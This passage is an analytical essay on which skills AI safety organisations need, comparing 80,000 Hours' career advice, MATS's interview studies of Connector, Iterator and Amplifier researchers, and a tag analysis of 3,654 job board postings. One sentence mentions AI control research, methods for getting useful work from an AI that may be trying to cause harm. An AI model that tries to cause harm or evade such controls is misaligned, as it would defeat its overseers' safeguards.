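80,000 Hours' career guide chapter, *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, is much more explicit about what makes a skill worth learning. Its four tests are whether a skill is useful in the jobs that do the most good, quick to learn relative to its value, transferable between jobs and problems, and likely to become more valuable because of AI. Management is highly transferable because nearly every organisation needs managers, whereas expertise in early Roman portraiture is not. Eight years of medical school has become riskier because the job market may look quite different by the end.

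80,000 Hours gives most of the space to the AI test, arguing that automation lowers the value of the skills it replaces but raises the value of those it can't yet replace. Its main example is the cash machine, which cut the number of clerks in an American bank branch from 21 to 13. Branches became so much cheaper to run that banks opened many more, and the total number of clerks rose for two decades. The clerks counted less money and spent more time talking to customers. Then online banking automated much more of the job, and the number of clerks fell.

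80,000 Hours uses four groups to predict which skills will gain value. It took them from co-founder Benjamin Todd's article *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025), which also gives the economic idea behind each group.

| Skills likely to gain value | Economic idea | An example that fits | One that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to automate | Low substitution | Setting an organisation's strategy | Routine translation |
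| Needed to put AI to use | Complementarity | Directing and checking AI agents | Tailoring bespoke Neapolitan suits |
| Produce things people would use far more of | High elasticity of demand | Taxi rides | Filing tax returns |
| Hard for others to learn | Inelastic labour supply | Wiring data centres | Waiting tables |

The tailor shows why the first two groups differ. AI can't easily replace him, but better AI doesn't create more work for him either, so his skill holds its value without gaining much. An electrician who specialises in data centres is in a stronger position, because AI companies need more data centres and other workers can't retrain quickly. In Northern Virginia, where many of these centres are, union electricians earn $59.50 an hour, about 37% above their union's national average.

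The argument that some skills are hard to automate is based on how developers train AI. Models first learn from text, mostly from the internet, so they do well at tasks that people have often described there. They then improve by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a grader scores each attempt. This works best when the grader can check an answer immediately, as in mathematics or coding. It works less well for tasks that are messy (with no clear instructions or measure of success) or long-horizon (with results that take months or years to appear), and building a company is both.

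This group is likely to keep shrinking. In June 2025, Todd wrote that AI could do software tasks of about an hour, and later models can do much longer ones. He had warned that AI was improving rapidly even at long, messy tasks. 80,000 Hours calls the choice of skills a moving target.

The chapter's rule is to look for skills that are valuable today and belong to at least two of the four groups. Todd had added "ideally all four". The two-group minimum is easy to meet. Waiting tables at a fancy restaurant arguably qualifies, since diners may prefer a human waiter and people eat out more as they get richer. Yet 80,000 Hours expects skills like this only to keep pace with the economy, because newcomers can learn them quickly. The rule works better for ruling skills out than for choosing among those that pass, which requires the other three tests.

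### The list that came out of the tests

The resulting list has several levels. Six skills are supposed to help in almost any career:

- using AI to solve real problems
- looking after yourself
- personal effectiveness
- prioritisation and decision-making
- social skills
- learning how to learn

80,000 Hours includes sleep and exercise because people who burn out get less done, though it is hard to see which two of the four groups they belong to.

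Four more are broad enough to build a career around: leadership and management, operations management, policy and political skills, and communications. The list then gives five specialist skills: machine learning research and engineering, AI governance and strategy, cyber and information security, expertise in an emerging power, and AI hardware. The secondary group that includes engineering also has economics, applied mathematics, robotics, synthetic biology, and some branches of philosophy and history.

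This arrangement partly fixes the mixture of activities and knowledge in the older list. Expertise in China is now listed as a specialism, separate from transferable abilities such as management. Organisation building is split into two entries, and machine learning has replaced general software skills. Research, one of the older list's seven skill sets, no longer has its own entry and is spread across several specialisms.

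Engineering seems to do better on these tests than its removal from the skills page would suggest. AI can't expand without work on robots, chips and data centres, and much of that work takes years to learn. Engineering is probably weakest on the test of whether a skill is useful in the most impactful jobs, since 80,000 Hours recommends robotics and data centre construction mainly as ways to earn money to give away.

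80,000 Hours also recommends combining skills, such as knowledge of AI or synthetic biology with policy or communication skills. In support, it cites the economist David Deming, who found that jobs needing both strong mathematical and strong social skills grew by about 7.2 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012, while jobs needing strong mathematics but few social skills shrank by about 3.3 points. The data end long before current AI, although Deming found the pattern still held in 2017.

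### Organisation building and research under the tests

Organisation building does well on usefulness. 80,000 Hours reports that a September 2025 survey of more than 20 AI safety organisations found the most demand for the skills of operations leads and staff, strong communications leads and research managers. The survey is unpublished, so outsiders can't check how the organisations were chosen or how the questions were worded. The skills are almost certainly transferable. On speed, Todd thinks leadership skills can be difficult to learn, but a beginner can start by managing a contractor or some volunteers, without first spending years on a degree.

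Some parts of this skill set do better on the AI test than others. Todd argues that management, entrepreneurship and strategy belong to all four groups: they are hard for AI, they let a leader get more out of AI, the world could use far more of them, and few people have them. The case for operations is less certain, because AI is already taking over some routine administration, and 80,000 Hours thinks operations teams may shrink even as the number of organisations grows. The skills page also lists legal and financial oversight under organisation building, but the chapter warns against training as a lawyer or accountant without serious thought about AI. The graduate at the logistics company should therefore try to move fairly soon from keeping the schedule to deciding what goes on it.

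The case for research is more mixed. It can clearly be useful, and Hilton considers talented researchers a key bottleneck in neglected areas where commercial and political incentives are weak. How well research skills transfer depends on the subject. Many academic fields require a doctorate, which makes them slow to enter. But AI governance is so new that few people have more than a couple of years' experience, so a newcomer can reach the forefront relatively quickly.

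Research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, is the part of research that does best on the AI test. As AI gets better at producing solutions, somebody has to decide which problems it should work on. 80,000 Hours considers research taste both hard to automate and complementary to AI, which satisfies its rule of two. Todd adds that most people find it hard to learn. Fact-finding and answering well-defined scientific questions are much more exposed to automation.

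Junior researchers often spend their time on the exposed parts of the work. Todd says that AI raises the value of senior leadership skills while making the entry-level jobs that used to teach them less valuable, and this seems to apply equally to research. He suggests finding a good mentor, and pursuing expertise only if you can reach the front of a field fast enough and stay there. A beginner can find that out only by trying, and the standard for expertise will keep rising in the meantime.

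### How much the choice of skill set matters

In its FAQ, 80,000 Hours still calls the difference in usefulness between its skill sets "probably relatively minor". But in the career guide chapter, it sorts skills by likely value and says that ignoring AI would be a bigger mistake than predicting its effects wrongly.

The two can both be right if most of the difference in future value lies within skill sets rather than between them. Suppose organisation building and research each contain five specialisms, which will be worth 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 in ten years' time. Both average 50, so a reader loses nothing by choosing between them on fit alone. But within each skill set, the best specialism is worth nine times as much as the worst. The gap might be that large between strategy and bookkeeping in organisation building, or between choosing research questions and looking up the answers in research.

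Even so, the FAQ's claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only the skills on the list at the time. In November 2024 the list included engineering, so a reader could reasonably conclude that engineering was about as useful as the other seven skills. By August 2026, 80,000 Hours had removed engineering but kept the claim. If it removes a skill whenever that skill starts to look much less useful, the differences between the remaining skills will always seem minor, but that doesn't help someone who has already spent two years learning the removed skill.

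The advice conflicts most sharply for someone whose best skill is one that AI does well, such as an outstanding translator. The FAQ says almost anything a person can really excel at is worth keeping on their shortlist, because excellence brings reputation and connections. Its example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who went from bodybuilding to films and then became governor of California. The chapter, however, lists translators among the people who should think seriously about AI before they train. The FAQ's argument depends on other people continuing to reward the skill, and they may stop paying much for excellent translation if cheap machine translation is nearly as good.

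In her case, future usefulness should probably count for more than it does in the FAQ. Her talent for languages might still help her become a China specialist or a communicator, and she could choose between those mostly on fit. Forecasts of usefulness also go out of date, as 80,000 Hours' change of mind about learning to code shows, so it would be better for her to favor a skill she can use elsewhere if the forecast is wrong.

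## The three researcher types in the MATS hiring interviews

Karnofsky's 2021 list and 80,000 Hours' skill sets both treat research more or less as one ability. The head of a research team has to be more specific, because someone who runs excellent experiments may be a poor manager and may never have had an idea for a new line of work. MATS sorts people in technical AI safety into three types: Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers. The types come from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a study that yams (an online name), Jones and colleagues published in May 2024. MATS updated the study with 23 interviews in late 2025.

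### The 31 interviews

MATS began the study to check a claim often repeated in the field, that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders. In the winter and spring of 2024, it held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, heads of organisations, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts. The claim was somewhat true, mostly for mid-sized organisations, but even those often needed people skills more than big ideas.

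All the interviewees spoke on condition of anonymity. This probably made them franker about hiring, but outsiders can't tell whose opinions they are reading. The study presents what yams and colleagues call a "collective, distilled consensus" and doesn't report how many people agreed on each point. It leaves out governance organisations because the team wasn't confident it had enough data on them.

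It also focuses on the jobs and grants that existed at the time. Most were for work on current AI methods, and the team thought there were few openings for purely theoretical research. The findings therefore describe whom employers and funders would pay. Some theorists think the field is neglecting the hardest problems, and interviews with the people who set its current priorities can't show whether those theorists are right.

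### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

A Connector is a strong conceptual thinker who links theories about how AI might become dangerous to experiments on current AI. The study's examples are Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Alex Turner and Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris helped develop AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work out of an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Most Connectors know enough to design and run experiments. They choose experiments based on their own theories, while other researchers may follow a hunch or work on whatever others in the field think is important.

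People take a long time to become Connectors because they have to absorb a lot of theory and then regularly argue about it with well-informed people, who are busy and tend to work in offices that outsiders can't just walk into. Until then they usually contribute little, whereas an experienced Connector may change the direction of the whole field. Connectors are also more prone than Iterators to sticking too closely to a first idea, and nobody can yet test many of their theories about superintelligent AI. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and helped write the study, told the podcast Into AI Safety that he once asked Shlegeris how to produce more people like him. Shlegeris suggested reading game theory textbooks, evolutionary biology, history and psychology.

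Employers find it very hard to spot a Connector in advance. A few interviewees thought a test of general intelligence or programming would be enough, but most thought several experts had to talk with the candidate at length, usually over weeks.

An Iterator is a strong experimenter who gets results quickly and uses each one to choose the next experiment. Ethan Perez is the main example, and the others are Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. A beginner may work on a problem simply because she has heard it is useful. With experience, she can predict how an experiment will turn out and knows exactly what to run as soon as computers become free. Kidd stresses that Iterators are more than engineers who carry out instructions. He thinks he was an Iterator as a physics doctoral student, when he tested his own new hypotheses within established theories.

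Iterators develop by running many experiments and discussing with other researchers which questions matter. Even inexperienced ones can be useful to a team with a lot of experiments to run, though a good technical recruit from another field may still need six months or more of preparation. Iterators are also easier to identify. If two postdocs had spent equal time in academia, yams and colleagues would pick the one with substantially more papers of the same quality. If two candidates had the same score on a programming test, they would pick the one who finished sooner. These measures are crude, because one good paper can take ten times as much work as another, and a timed test may favour someone whose code nobody else can maintain.

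Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute mainly by managing people and projects, communicating and coordinating. They rarely come up with research ideas. A great Amplifier will do whatever most needs doing, even if it carries little prestige. Kidd compares Amplifiers to technical program managers at software companies, who may write little code but have to understand how the engineers work. He thinks people in effective altruism have been wrong to call everything except research "operations". Operations staff at MATS may read machine learning papers for fun, but they typically haven't done research.

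MATS's own research managers are Amplifiers. They talk with researchers and their mentors, keep projects on schedule and try to notice problems that a researcher hasn't mentioned. Some researchers want detailed discussion of their experiments, while others mostly need help with planning or someone to talk to about the strain of an intensive programme. MATS's autumn 2026 job posting, *Research Manager*, requires two to five years' experience in managing projects, research or people, or in technical research, governance or mentoring.

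Amplifiers have such varied careers that employers struggle to say what to look for, but management experience is a strong sign of a good candidate. Most learn on the job, often in other industries. The wider labour market has plenty of people with these skills, and AI safety organisations often succeed in hiring Amplifiers who know little about the field. Even so, the study found that too few were arriving from elsewhere to meet demand, and too few technical staff were moving into management. Kidd said on the podcast that the field has no clear way of training Amplifiers, and that relatively few people who complete MATS become one. The graduate at the logistics company would learn to manage there, but would have to learn the technical side of the job elsewhere.

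Few people fit only one type, and experienced researchers often have the strengths of several. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd named Hendrycks as an Iterator but added that he may cross some boundaries between the types.

Charlie Rogers-Smith and Rohin Shah had already distinguished research leads from research contributors, whom Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, called helpers. Leads set the direction and usually have a doctorate, while contributors carry out the leads' projects and need less research experience. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* still uses this division and says strong software engineers could apply for contributor roles straight away.

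John Wentworth wrote in *MATS Models* that he put his own MATS participants in teams of three in the summer of 2022. Each team had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", his blend of "distiller" and "facilitator".

Leads and contributors differ largely in seniority, so an ambitious contributor would hope to become a lead. The MATS types describe kinds of work, and people can become senior in any of them. An experienced Iterator may lead a team without founding a new research direction. Wentworth's roles look more like the MATS types, but he was testing how to put a team together, whereas the MATS interviews were about whom existing organisations wanted to hire.

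### What employers wanted in 2024

The answer depended mainly on the size of the employer. yams and colleagues summarised the preferences as follows.

| Where people would work | Preference in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators over Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 full-time staff | Iterators over machine learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 full-time staff | Amplifiers over Iterators |
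| Independent research | Iterators over Connectors |

The large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They wanted experienced Iterators who could work through it without writing up every intermediate result. They also expected very good software skills, because a weaker programmer could easily get lost in their large codebases.

A small organisation usually exists because one Connector had an idea and wanted a team to pursue it. Hiring a second Connector would bring in a second idea before there were enough people to test the first. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, they replied that the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people didn't have very good ones. These organisations didn't need many Amplifiers either, because they were short of money and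 the founders could usually manage a handful of people themselves.

This changed as an organisation approached about twenty people and needed someone to manage staff and projects. Interviewees at several growing organisations wanted an Amplifier who also had strong research vision, but found that people with vision tended to be worse at compromise. They chose the cooperative candidates because the existing leaders could supply the vision.

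Independent researchers have no employer, so MATS asked their funders. They said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few promising research directions and fewer speculative new ones. MATS took this to mean that funders would prefer people to approach the work as Iterators. Universities also mostly wanted Iterators, but they valued Connectors more than companies or small organisations did, because academics like research that links today's models to older ideas about artificial intelligence.

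Many applicants to MATS and similar programmes wanted to be Connectors, the type that employers wanted least. MATS decided to favour Iterators in admissions and to avoid selection methods that would screen out Amplifiers. It remained open to Connectors, but concluded that it should judge them less by what they produced during its ten-week research phase.

### The missing chief executives

A commenter on the study pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company that already has one will say none, even though it may owe its existence to that person. A co-author replied that the team had deliberately said little about who was needed to found new organisations, partly because that depended on complicated questions about the whole field's strategy.

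The interviews couldn't measure demand from organisations that didn't exist yet, which is where many Connectors would end up. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hardly anyone hires Connectors because the good ones are already well known, and often already lead an organisation. So Connectors could be extremely valuable even if there are few vacancies for them. But the shortage of vacancies is still bad for a beginner who wants to become one, because she may spend years developing ideas before anyone pays for them, and the ideas may turn out not to be good.

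Jacob Haimes, who hosts Into AI Safety, raised a similar worry. A friend had told him that training so many Iterators was like training paralegals instead of lawyers, and he wondered who would come up with the ideas for them to test. Kidd answered that Iterators do much more original thinking than the comparison suggests, and that people who run labs tell him they already have more ideas than they can test.

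His first answer is a fair correction, although Haimes had met one or two MATS graduates who were strong technically but weaker at forming and testing hypotheses. The second answer has the same weakness as the survey, since people who founded labs to pursue their own ideas would naturally prefer more staff to more ideas. Kidd acknowledged that some researchers consider all the current ideas hopeless. He doubted they would recognise a good one, because the arguments they use to reject existing ideas could rule out almost anything.

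### Fifty Iterators and ten managers

According to a co-author's comment, many interviewees said they wanted something like fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. This doesn't necessarily mean that Iterators are the most valuable type.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, disagreed that companies like theirs needed Iterators most. The team considered managers its most important hires, because a shortage was likely to limit its growth. Managers were hard to recruit because the team wanted people who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing and were enthusiastic about its plans. The commenter also thought the study undervalued research engineers, who had solved hard problems that would otherwise have made one of the team's recent papers impossible.

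The co-author thought this was consistent with the study. One manager makes it possible to hire five to ten more Iterators. If the manager deserves credit for about half of what those Iterators produce, she is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. The co-author counted research engineers as a kind of Iterator with somewhat different technical skills.

Suppose an employer hires the fifty Iterators and ten managers, and forms ten teams of five Iterators and one manager. By the co-author's reckoning, each manager gets credit for 2.5 Iterators' worth of work, and each Iterator for half of her own. Each manager therefore contributes five times as much as each Iterator, even though the employer wanted five times as many Iterators. Headcount is a better guide to how many jobs there will be, and value per person is a better guide to how much good someone will do in one. Neither measures how many other people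 are applying.

The figure of 2.5 to 5 assumes that the employer couldn't have hired the team without the manager. Daniel Filan, then a senior research manager at MATS, made a different calculation in MATS's account of the job. Researchers in the programme estimated that research management helped them get 18% more done, so a manager who supports six of them adds the output of about one extra researcher (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). Filan called it plausible but not obvious that one could take these numbers at face value. One former participant thought their research manager had improved their productivity by more than 100%.

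Filan's estimate is lower mainly because his researchers would have been there anyway. If a team already has enough managers to take on new staff, another manager may add about as much as Filan calculated. If it has money and good applicants but nobody to supervise them, the higher figure is more realistic.

Another commenter argued that additional Iterators would become less useful as a field grew. A hundred people already working on interpretability, for instance, would probably have taken most of the easy problems. The co-author agreed in principle but thought each research direction could probably absorb more than a hundred extra Iterators, given enough managers and money. They also guessed that five Iterators, an Amplifier and a Connector would achieve more in interpretability than thirty Iterators. If that is roughly right, the most useful person to add depends on who is already there,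 so a general ranking of the three types would be misleading.

### What had changed by late 2025

John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews for the update, at AI companies, funders, think tanks, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations based on its own knowledge of the field and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

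Technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise beginners. Each can supervise only a few well, so many organisations with money to spend still turned down promising juniors and looked for people who could work almost independently from the start. A bad hire would waste scarce supervision, so employers were cautious and put more trust in a recommendation from a researcher they knew than in qualifications, interviews or even publications. This is hard on newcomers, who need to have worked with one established researcher before another will take them on. MATS says fellowships help. Although it runs one itself, its argument is reasonable, because a fellowship lets a mentor watch someone work for months.

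In a few large organisations, the obstacle was bureaucratic. They had room for more staff, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

Managers had become stretched. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some people at OpenAI were managing ten to twenty others, and that he believed one manager on an Anthropic safety team had eighteen. Under the co-author's 2024 formula, that manager would be worth nine employees. The formula presumably breaks down well below eighteen people, because it assumes that the eighteenth gets as much useful supervision as the first.

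The update also separated two kinds of safety job at AI companies. Research staff test new ideas, while production staff build the successful ones into the models that customers use. A production engineer who reduces a model's harmful answers has to avoid making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. People can't learn this work outside the companies, and it takes senior software skills that usually come from years in industry. Companies therefore tend to fill these jobs with their own engineers, so outsiders have a better chance at a research job, especially if they know a subject such as testing language models. The Iterator category doesn't show which of the two jobs a person could do.

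### What employers expected from automation

Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They were moving towards AI agents that could write a whole software feature without help. Senior engineers got far more out of these tools because they could see when the code was badly designed and tell the AI how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the AI wrote, and the messy code had to be rewritten later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgment, interpersonal skills and the ability to direct AI systems.

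Employers still mostly wanted Iterators at the end of 2025, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. If experiments become easy to run, an organisation can test far more ideas and may run out of good ones. In the 2024 interviews, by contrast, predictions about future needs showed no consistent trend.

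In January 2026, Kidd predicted that Amplifiers would probably be the type most in demand within a year or two. He also expected AI to take over technical work, leaving a shortage mainly of people who can manage, build networks and work well with others. The two forecasts are compatible if organisations want a few more Connectors, each very valuable, and a larger number of Amplifiers. Kidd's forecast is less convincing if AI replaces many of the Iterators whom Amplifiers would have managed. He advised Iterators to learn to manage people and AI systems, so he may expect Amplifiers to supervise AI as well. The interviews provide little evidence on whether good managers of people would also be good at that.

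MATS identified research taste as perhaps the most essential skill that candidates lacked, and the hardest to develop. MATS also uses the term for planning projects of a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance. Experienced Iterators need it as well as Connectors.

It is also hard to test. Some organisations found that a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them see four to five times as many candidates. These trials would show who works well in a particular team, but seem unlikely to reveal much about research taste. Midway through its programme, MATS asks participants to write a plan explaining which danger from AI their research addresses and how it would help. The plan affects whether MATS extends their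 place.

Kidd told Into AI Safety that he had read a lot about research taste and found no solid method for teaching it. He thinks people mainly need repeated attempts at forming a hypothesis, testing it and working out why they were right or wrong. A good mentor helps, but mentors vary, and workshops can't make up for a poor one.

A reader of the update asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 study held up. The author replied that MATS hadn't explicitly assessed it, but thought the three types were still sound and that employers' emphasis was shifting. They said AI companies still wanted Iterators, but were increasingly looking for a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with exceptional research taste. The author suggested looking again in two years. The survival of the labels is only weak evidence that the study held up, because MATS was already using them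 when it held the new interviews. A better test would be to ask the organisations from 2024 whom they went on to hire and whether those people did well.

### The skills wanted in governance

Unlike the 2024 study, the update covers governance, but MATS did fewer interviews in that area and its conclusions about it are less certain. The main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, what regulators can do or how officials make policy.

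They could learn some of this from books, but much of the knowledge is tacit, such as knowing when to raise a proposal, how to get it through a bureaucracy and how to build relationships across party lines. Employers thought people had to learn this tacit part through internships and mentoring inside government. They recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks where real negotiations took place, and considered this far more valuable than an isolated policy project.

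Governance staff also spend much of their time explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. Employers said social skills separated successful candidates from others who were equally good at analysis. The successful ones could work with people who disagreed with them, accept partial victories and keep going when the process was frustrating.

According to the update, many of these jobs broadly fit the Amplifier type but are more nuanced, because they involve turning a high-level idea into something a government actually does. The fit seems loose, since an Amplifier in a research team mostly helps colleagues who already share her goals, while someone in governance often has to win over officials who don't. Karnofsky's political and bureaucratic aptitude probably describes that work better.

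## The skill tags on 3,654 job postings

MATS talked to a few dozen employers to learn what they wanted, but job adverts give a picture, though a cruder one, of many more. In January 2026 Weronika Zurek, who has a master's degree in applied psychology, joined the Astra Fellowship, a six-month programme in the San Francisco Bay Area, to work on field-building. She expected to find plenty of published material on the skills that AI safety organisations need, but most of what she found was scattered or unpublished, so she turned to the most obvious source, the 80,000 Hours job board.

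Conor Barnes, who runs the board, gave Zurek data on its 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026. Zurek did most of the analysis herself. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped her design the spreadsheet, look for patterns and check for mistakes.

### How a posting gets its tags

80,000 Hours, rather than the employer, chooses the tags. It gives each posting one to three, covering only the most important skills. A think tank director may need to write well, raise money and understand AI, but the posting might be tagged only "management" and "policy".

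80,000 Hours says the reviewers normally look at a vacancy for less than a minute if they already know the organisation and the type of job. In *Open position*, its 2022 advert for someone to run the board, it said that a curator worked with an outsourced team to gather and select the vacancies each week. 80,000 Hours says that deciding what to include and how to categorise it is difficult, and that it has surely got some of these decisions wrong. Zurek doesn't report any test of whether two people would give the same posting the same tags.

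| Skill tag | Share of all postings | Postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43.0% | 1,571 |
| Policy | 24.4% | 890 |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 758 |
| Operations | 19.2% | 702 |
| Information security | 18.7% | 683 |
| Management | 14.0% | 512 |
| Strategy | 12.2% of those since June 2024 | 298 |
| Outreach | 6.9% | 253 |
| Data | 2.3% | 83 |
| Legal | 1.2% | 44 |
| Finance | 1.2% | 43 |
| Other | 4.8% | 176 |

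The shares add up to more than 100% because many postings have two or three tags. Legal and finance jobs barely appear, though that may reflect what 80,000 Hours lists as much as what employers need.

80,000 Hours had no separate strategy tag until mid-2024 and put strategy jobs under operations before then, so the 702 operations postings include an unknown number of them. Claude estimated the true operations figure at about 554 (15.2%), using the ratio between the two tags since the split. Zurek doesn't consider the estimate very reliable, because the ratio may have been quite different earlier. Some postings since the split also have both tags, so taking every strategy job out of operations would remove some that belong there. The graduate at the logistics company would want the two kinds of work kept apart, since 80,000 Hours expects AI to take over routine administration much sooner than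 strategy.

Until October 2022, 80,000 Hours used the tag "engineering" for both programmers and people who build physical things. According to an essay republished by The Nonlinear Library, 80,000 Hours split the tag after its writers asked for the change. The split predates Zurek's data, but it shows that the categories depend partly on who requests changes.

Research is the most common tag by a wide margin, but it covers very different jobs. About a quarter of research postings also have the policy tag, and nearly as many have the software engineering tag. The tag also doesn't distinguish MATS's Connectors from its Iterators.

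A skill that appears in many postings can also attract many applicants. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, her later review of what others had written about hiring, Zurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026 alone. The board averaged only about 520 research postings a year, including policy research. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since many fellows find work that is never posted on the board. But a beginner who chose research because it tops the table would be ignoring how many people she would be competing with.

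### What different employers advertise

Zurek also compared four groups of employers, which account for 1,700 postings. She found that Claude often misclassified private companies as nonprofits, so she grouped employers by simple rules instead, such as looking for "university" or "college" in the name.

| Skill tag | AI companies (645) | Public institutions (386) | Nonprofits (440) | Universities (229) |
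|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 37.1% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 85.6% |
| Policy | 14.0% | 54.9% | 29.8% | 22.3% |
| Software engineering | 39.2% | 23.6% | – | – |
| Information security | 48.7% | – | – | 19.7% |
| Outreach | – | – | 20.9% | – |

A dash means that Zurek gave no figure, usually because the tag wasn't among the group's most common.

The AI companies differ most from other employers in information security, which Karnofsky had already listed separately in 2021. Almost half of their postings have that tag, compared with about 12% of other employers' postings. Anthropic's many postings didn't distort the result much, since 45.5% of them have the tag.

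80,000 Hours' choice of which jobs to list may have distorted it more. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (July 2024), Raemon accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless. Barnes replied that the board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety jobs, a small percentage of those the company advertised. He thought even a reckless company should keep its models from leaking, so people who protected them could still do good.

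The 48.7% figure therefore describes the jobs that 80,000 Hours picked from these companies. Readers who trust 80,000 Hours to judge which jobs are useful can treat it as a description of the useful jobs there. It is a poor guide to the companies' overall hiring, because most of their openings for recruiters, salespeople and accountants would never appear in the data.

The same problem affects Zurek's conclusion that people with a strong outreach background will probably find work at nonprofits but not at AI companies or public institutions. An AI company may well advertise press officer jobs that 80,000 Hours has no interest in listing. Even on the board, the 53 nonprofits posted only 92 of the 253 outreach jobs, and Zurek doesn't say who posted the other 161.

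More than half of the public institutions' postings came from the UK AI Security Institute, for which Zurek gives separate figures. Subtracting those leaves 171 postings from the other institutions, mostly government bodies in Britain and America.

| Skill tag | UK AI Security Institute (215) | Other public institutions (171) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 54.4% | 40.4% |
| Policy | 39.1% | 74.9% |
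| Software engineering | 33.0% | 11.7% |

The average of 54.9% for policy describes neither group well. A programmer who hopes to work for a government should mostly look at the institute, while someone with policy skills can choose from many more employers.

### Which tags go together

Zurek counted how often pairs of tags appear on the same posting. These counts are hard to interpret on their own, because two common tags will often appear together by chance. For example, 758 of the 3,654 postings (about 20.7%) have the software engineering tag. If that tag had nothing to do with information security, about 142 of the 683 information security postings would have it too (758 × 683 / 3,654). The actual number is 231, or 1.6 times as many.

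| Pair of tags | Postings with both | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and information security | 231 | 142 | 1.63 |
| Operations and management | 153 | 98 | 1.56 |
| Research and software engineering | 362 | 326 | 1.11 |
| Research and policy | 414 | 383 | 1.08 |
| Policy and management | 108 | 125 | 0.87 |
| Research and management | 148 | 220 | 0.67 |
| Research and information security | 192 | 294 | 0.65 |

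No posting has more than three tags, and this alone lowers the ratios, so a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that employers rarely want both skills together. Suppose the board had twelve equally common tags and staff gave every posting two of them at random. Each tag would appear on a sixth of the postings, so the calculation would predict each pair on one posting in 36. But twelve tags make 66 possible pairs and each posting has only one pair, so each pair would appear on one posting in 66. The ratio would be 0.55 for every pair.

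The size of this effect on the real board can be roughly estimated from the counts in Zurek's table, which add up to 6,013 tags, or 1.65 per posting. If the tags were independent, the postings would contain about 4,230 pairs. Because each posting has one to three tags, the actual number must be between about 2,360 and 3,540, depending on how many postings have three. The average ratio must therefore be between 0.56 and 0.84.

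Against that average, 0.65 and 0.67 look ordinary. The postings don't suggest that employers avoid combining research with management or information security, or that these skills are especially connected. Software engineering and information security do go together, at two to three times the average ratio. So do operations and management, although some of those postings may be older strategy jobs. Since strategy got its own tag, about 35% of strategy postings have also had the management tag.

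One of Zurek's main findings was that employers often need research alongside other skills, such as management, information security, software engineering or policy. The tags support this for policy and software engineering, where nearly half of the postings are also tagged research. Only 28% of information security postings and 29% of management postings are, compared with 43% of all postings. The raw counts for those two overlaps, 192 and 148, look large mainly because so many postings are tagged research.

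So a security specialist who learns to do research would qualify for more jobs, but she would find jobs that combine her specialty with research less often than a policy specialist would. Zurek also suggests that people with management or information security backgrounds may be particularly promising candidates for research programmes. That may be true, but it needs other evidence, such as how people with those backgrounds have done in past programmes.

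Zurek's claim that there is strong demand for people who combine skills is better supported. The tag counts imply that between 32% and 65% of postings have more than one tag. But not all of these jobs call for a hybrid in Karnofsky's sense. Someone who writes the code for machine learning experiments needs both research and software skills, but may have learned them together in one ordinary job.

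### Should researchers become leaders?

Zurek searched the job titles for words such as "Chief", "Head", "Director" and "Founder", left out assistants, and found 349 leadership postings at 142 organisations.

| Skill tag | Share of leadership postings |
|---|---|
| Management | 52.4% |
| Operations | 35.5% |
| Policy | 33.8% |
| Strategy | 27.2% |
| Research | 8.6% |
| Information security | 6.0% |
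| Software engineering | 2.9% |

The most common combinations were management with operations (20.9%), with strategy (16%) and with policy (15.5%). Zurek had expected many of these jobs to need a technical or research background. She concluded that turning researchers into leaders was probably the wrong approach, and that field-builders should look for people with broader backgrounds. She also warned against reading too much into the low figure for research, because many leaders may need some technical knowledge that the tags don't record.

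That warning deserves more weight than she gave it. Almost every chief or director has to manage something, yet nearly half of these postings lack the management tag. The research tag could easily also be missing from jobs that involve research.

The search also missed most jobs that combine research with management, although a researcher who takes one becomes a leader in the ordinary sense of the word. On the whole board, 148 postings have both tags. Only about 30 of the leadership postings have the research tag, so at least 118 of the 148 must have titles that Zurek's search didn't catch, perhaps "research manager" or "team lead". Some of these jobs may be for the senior supervisors whom employers told MATS they couldn't find.

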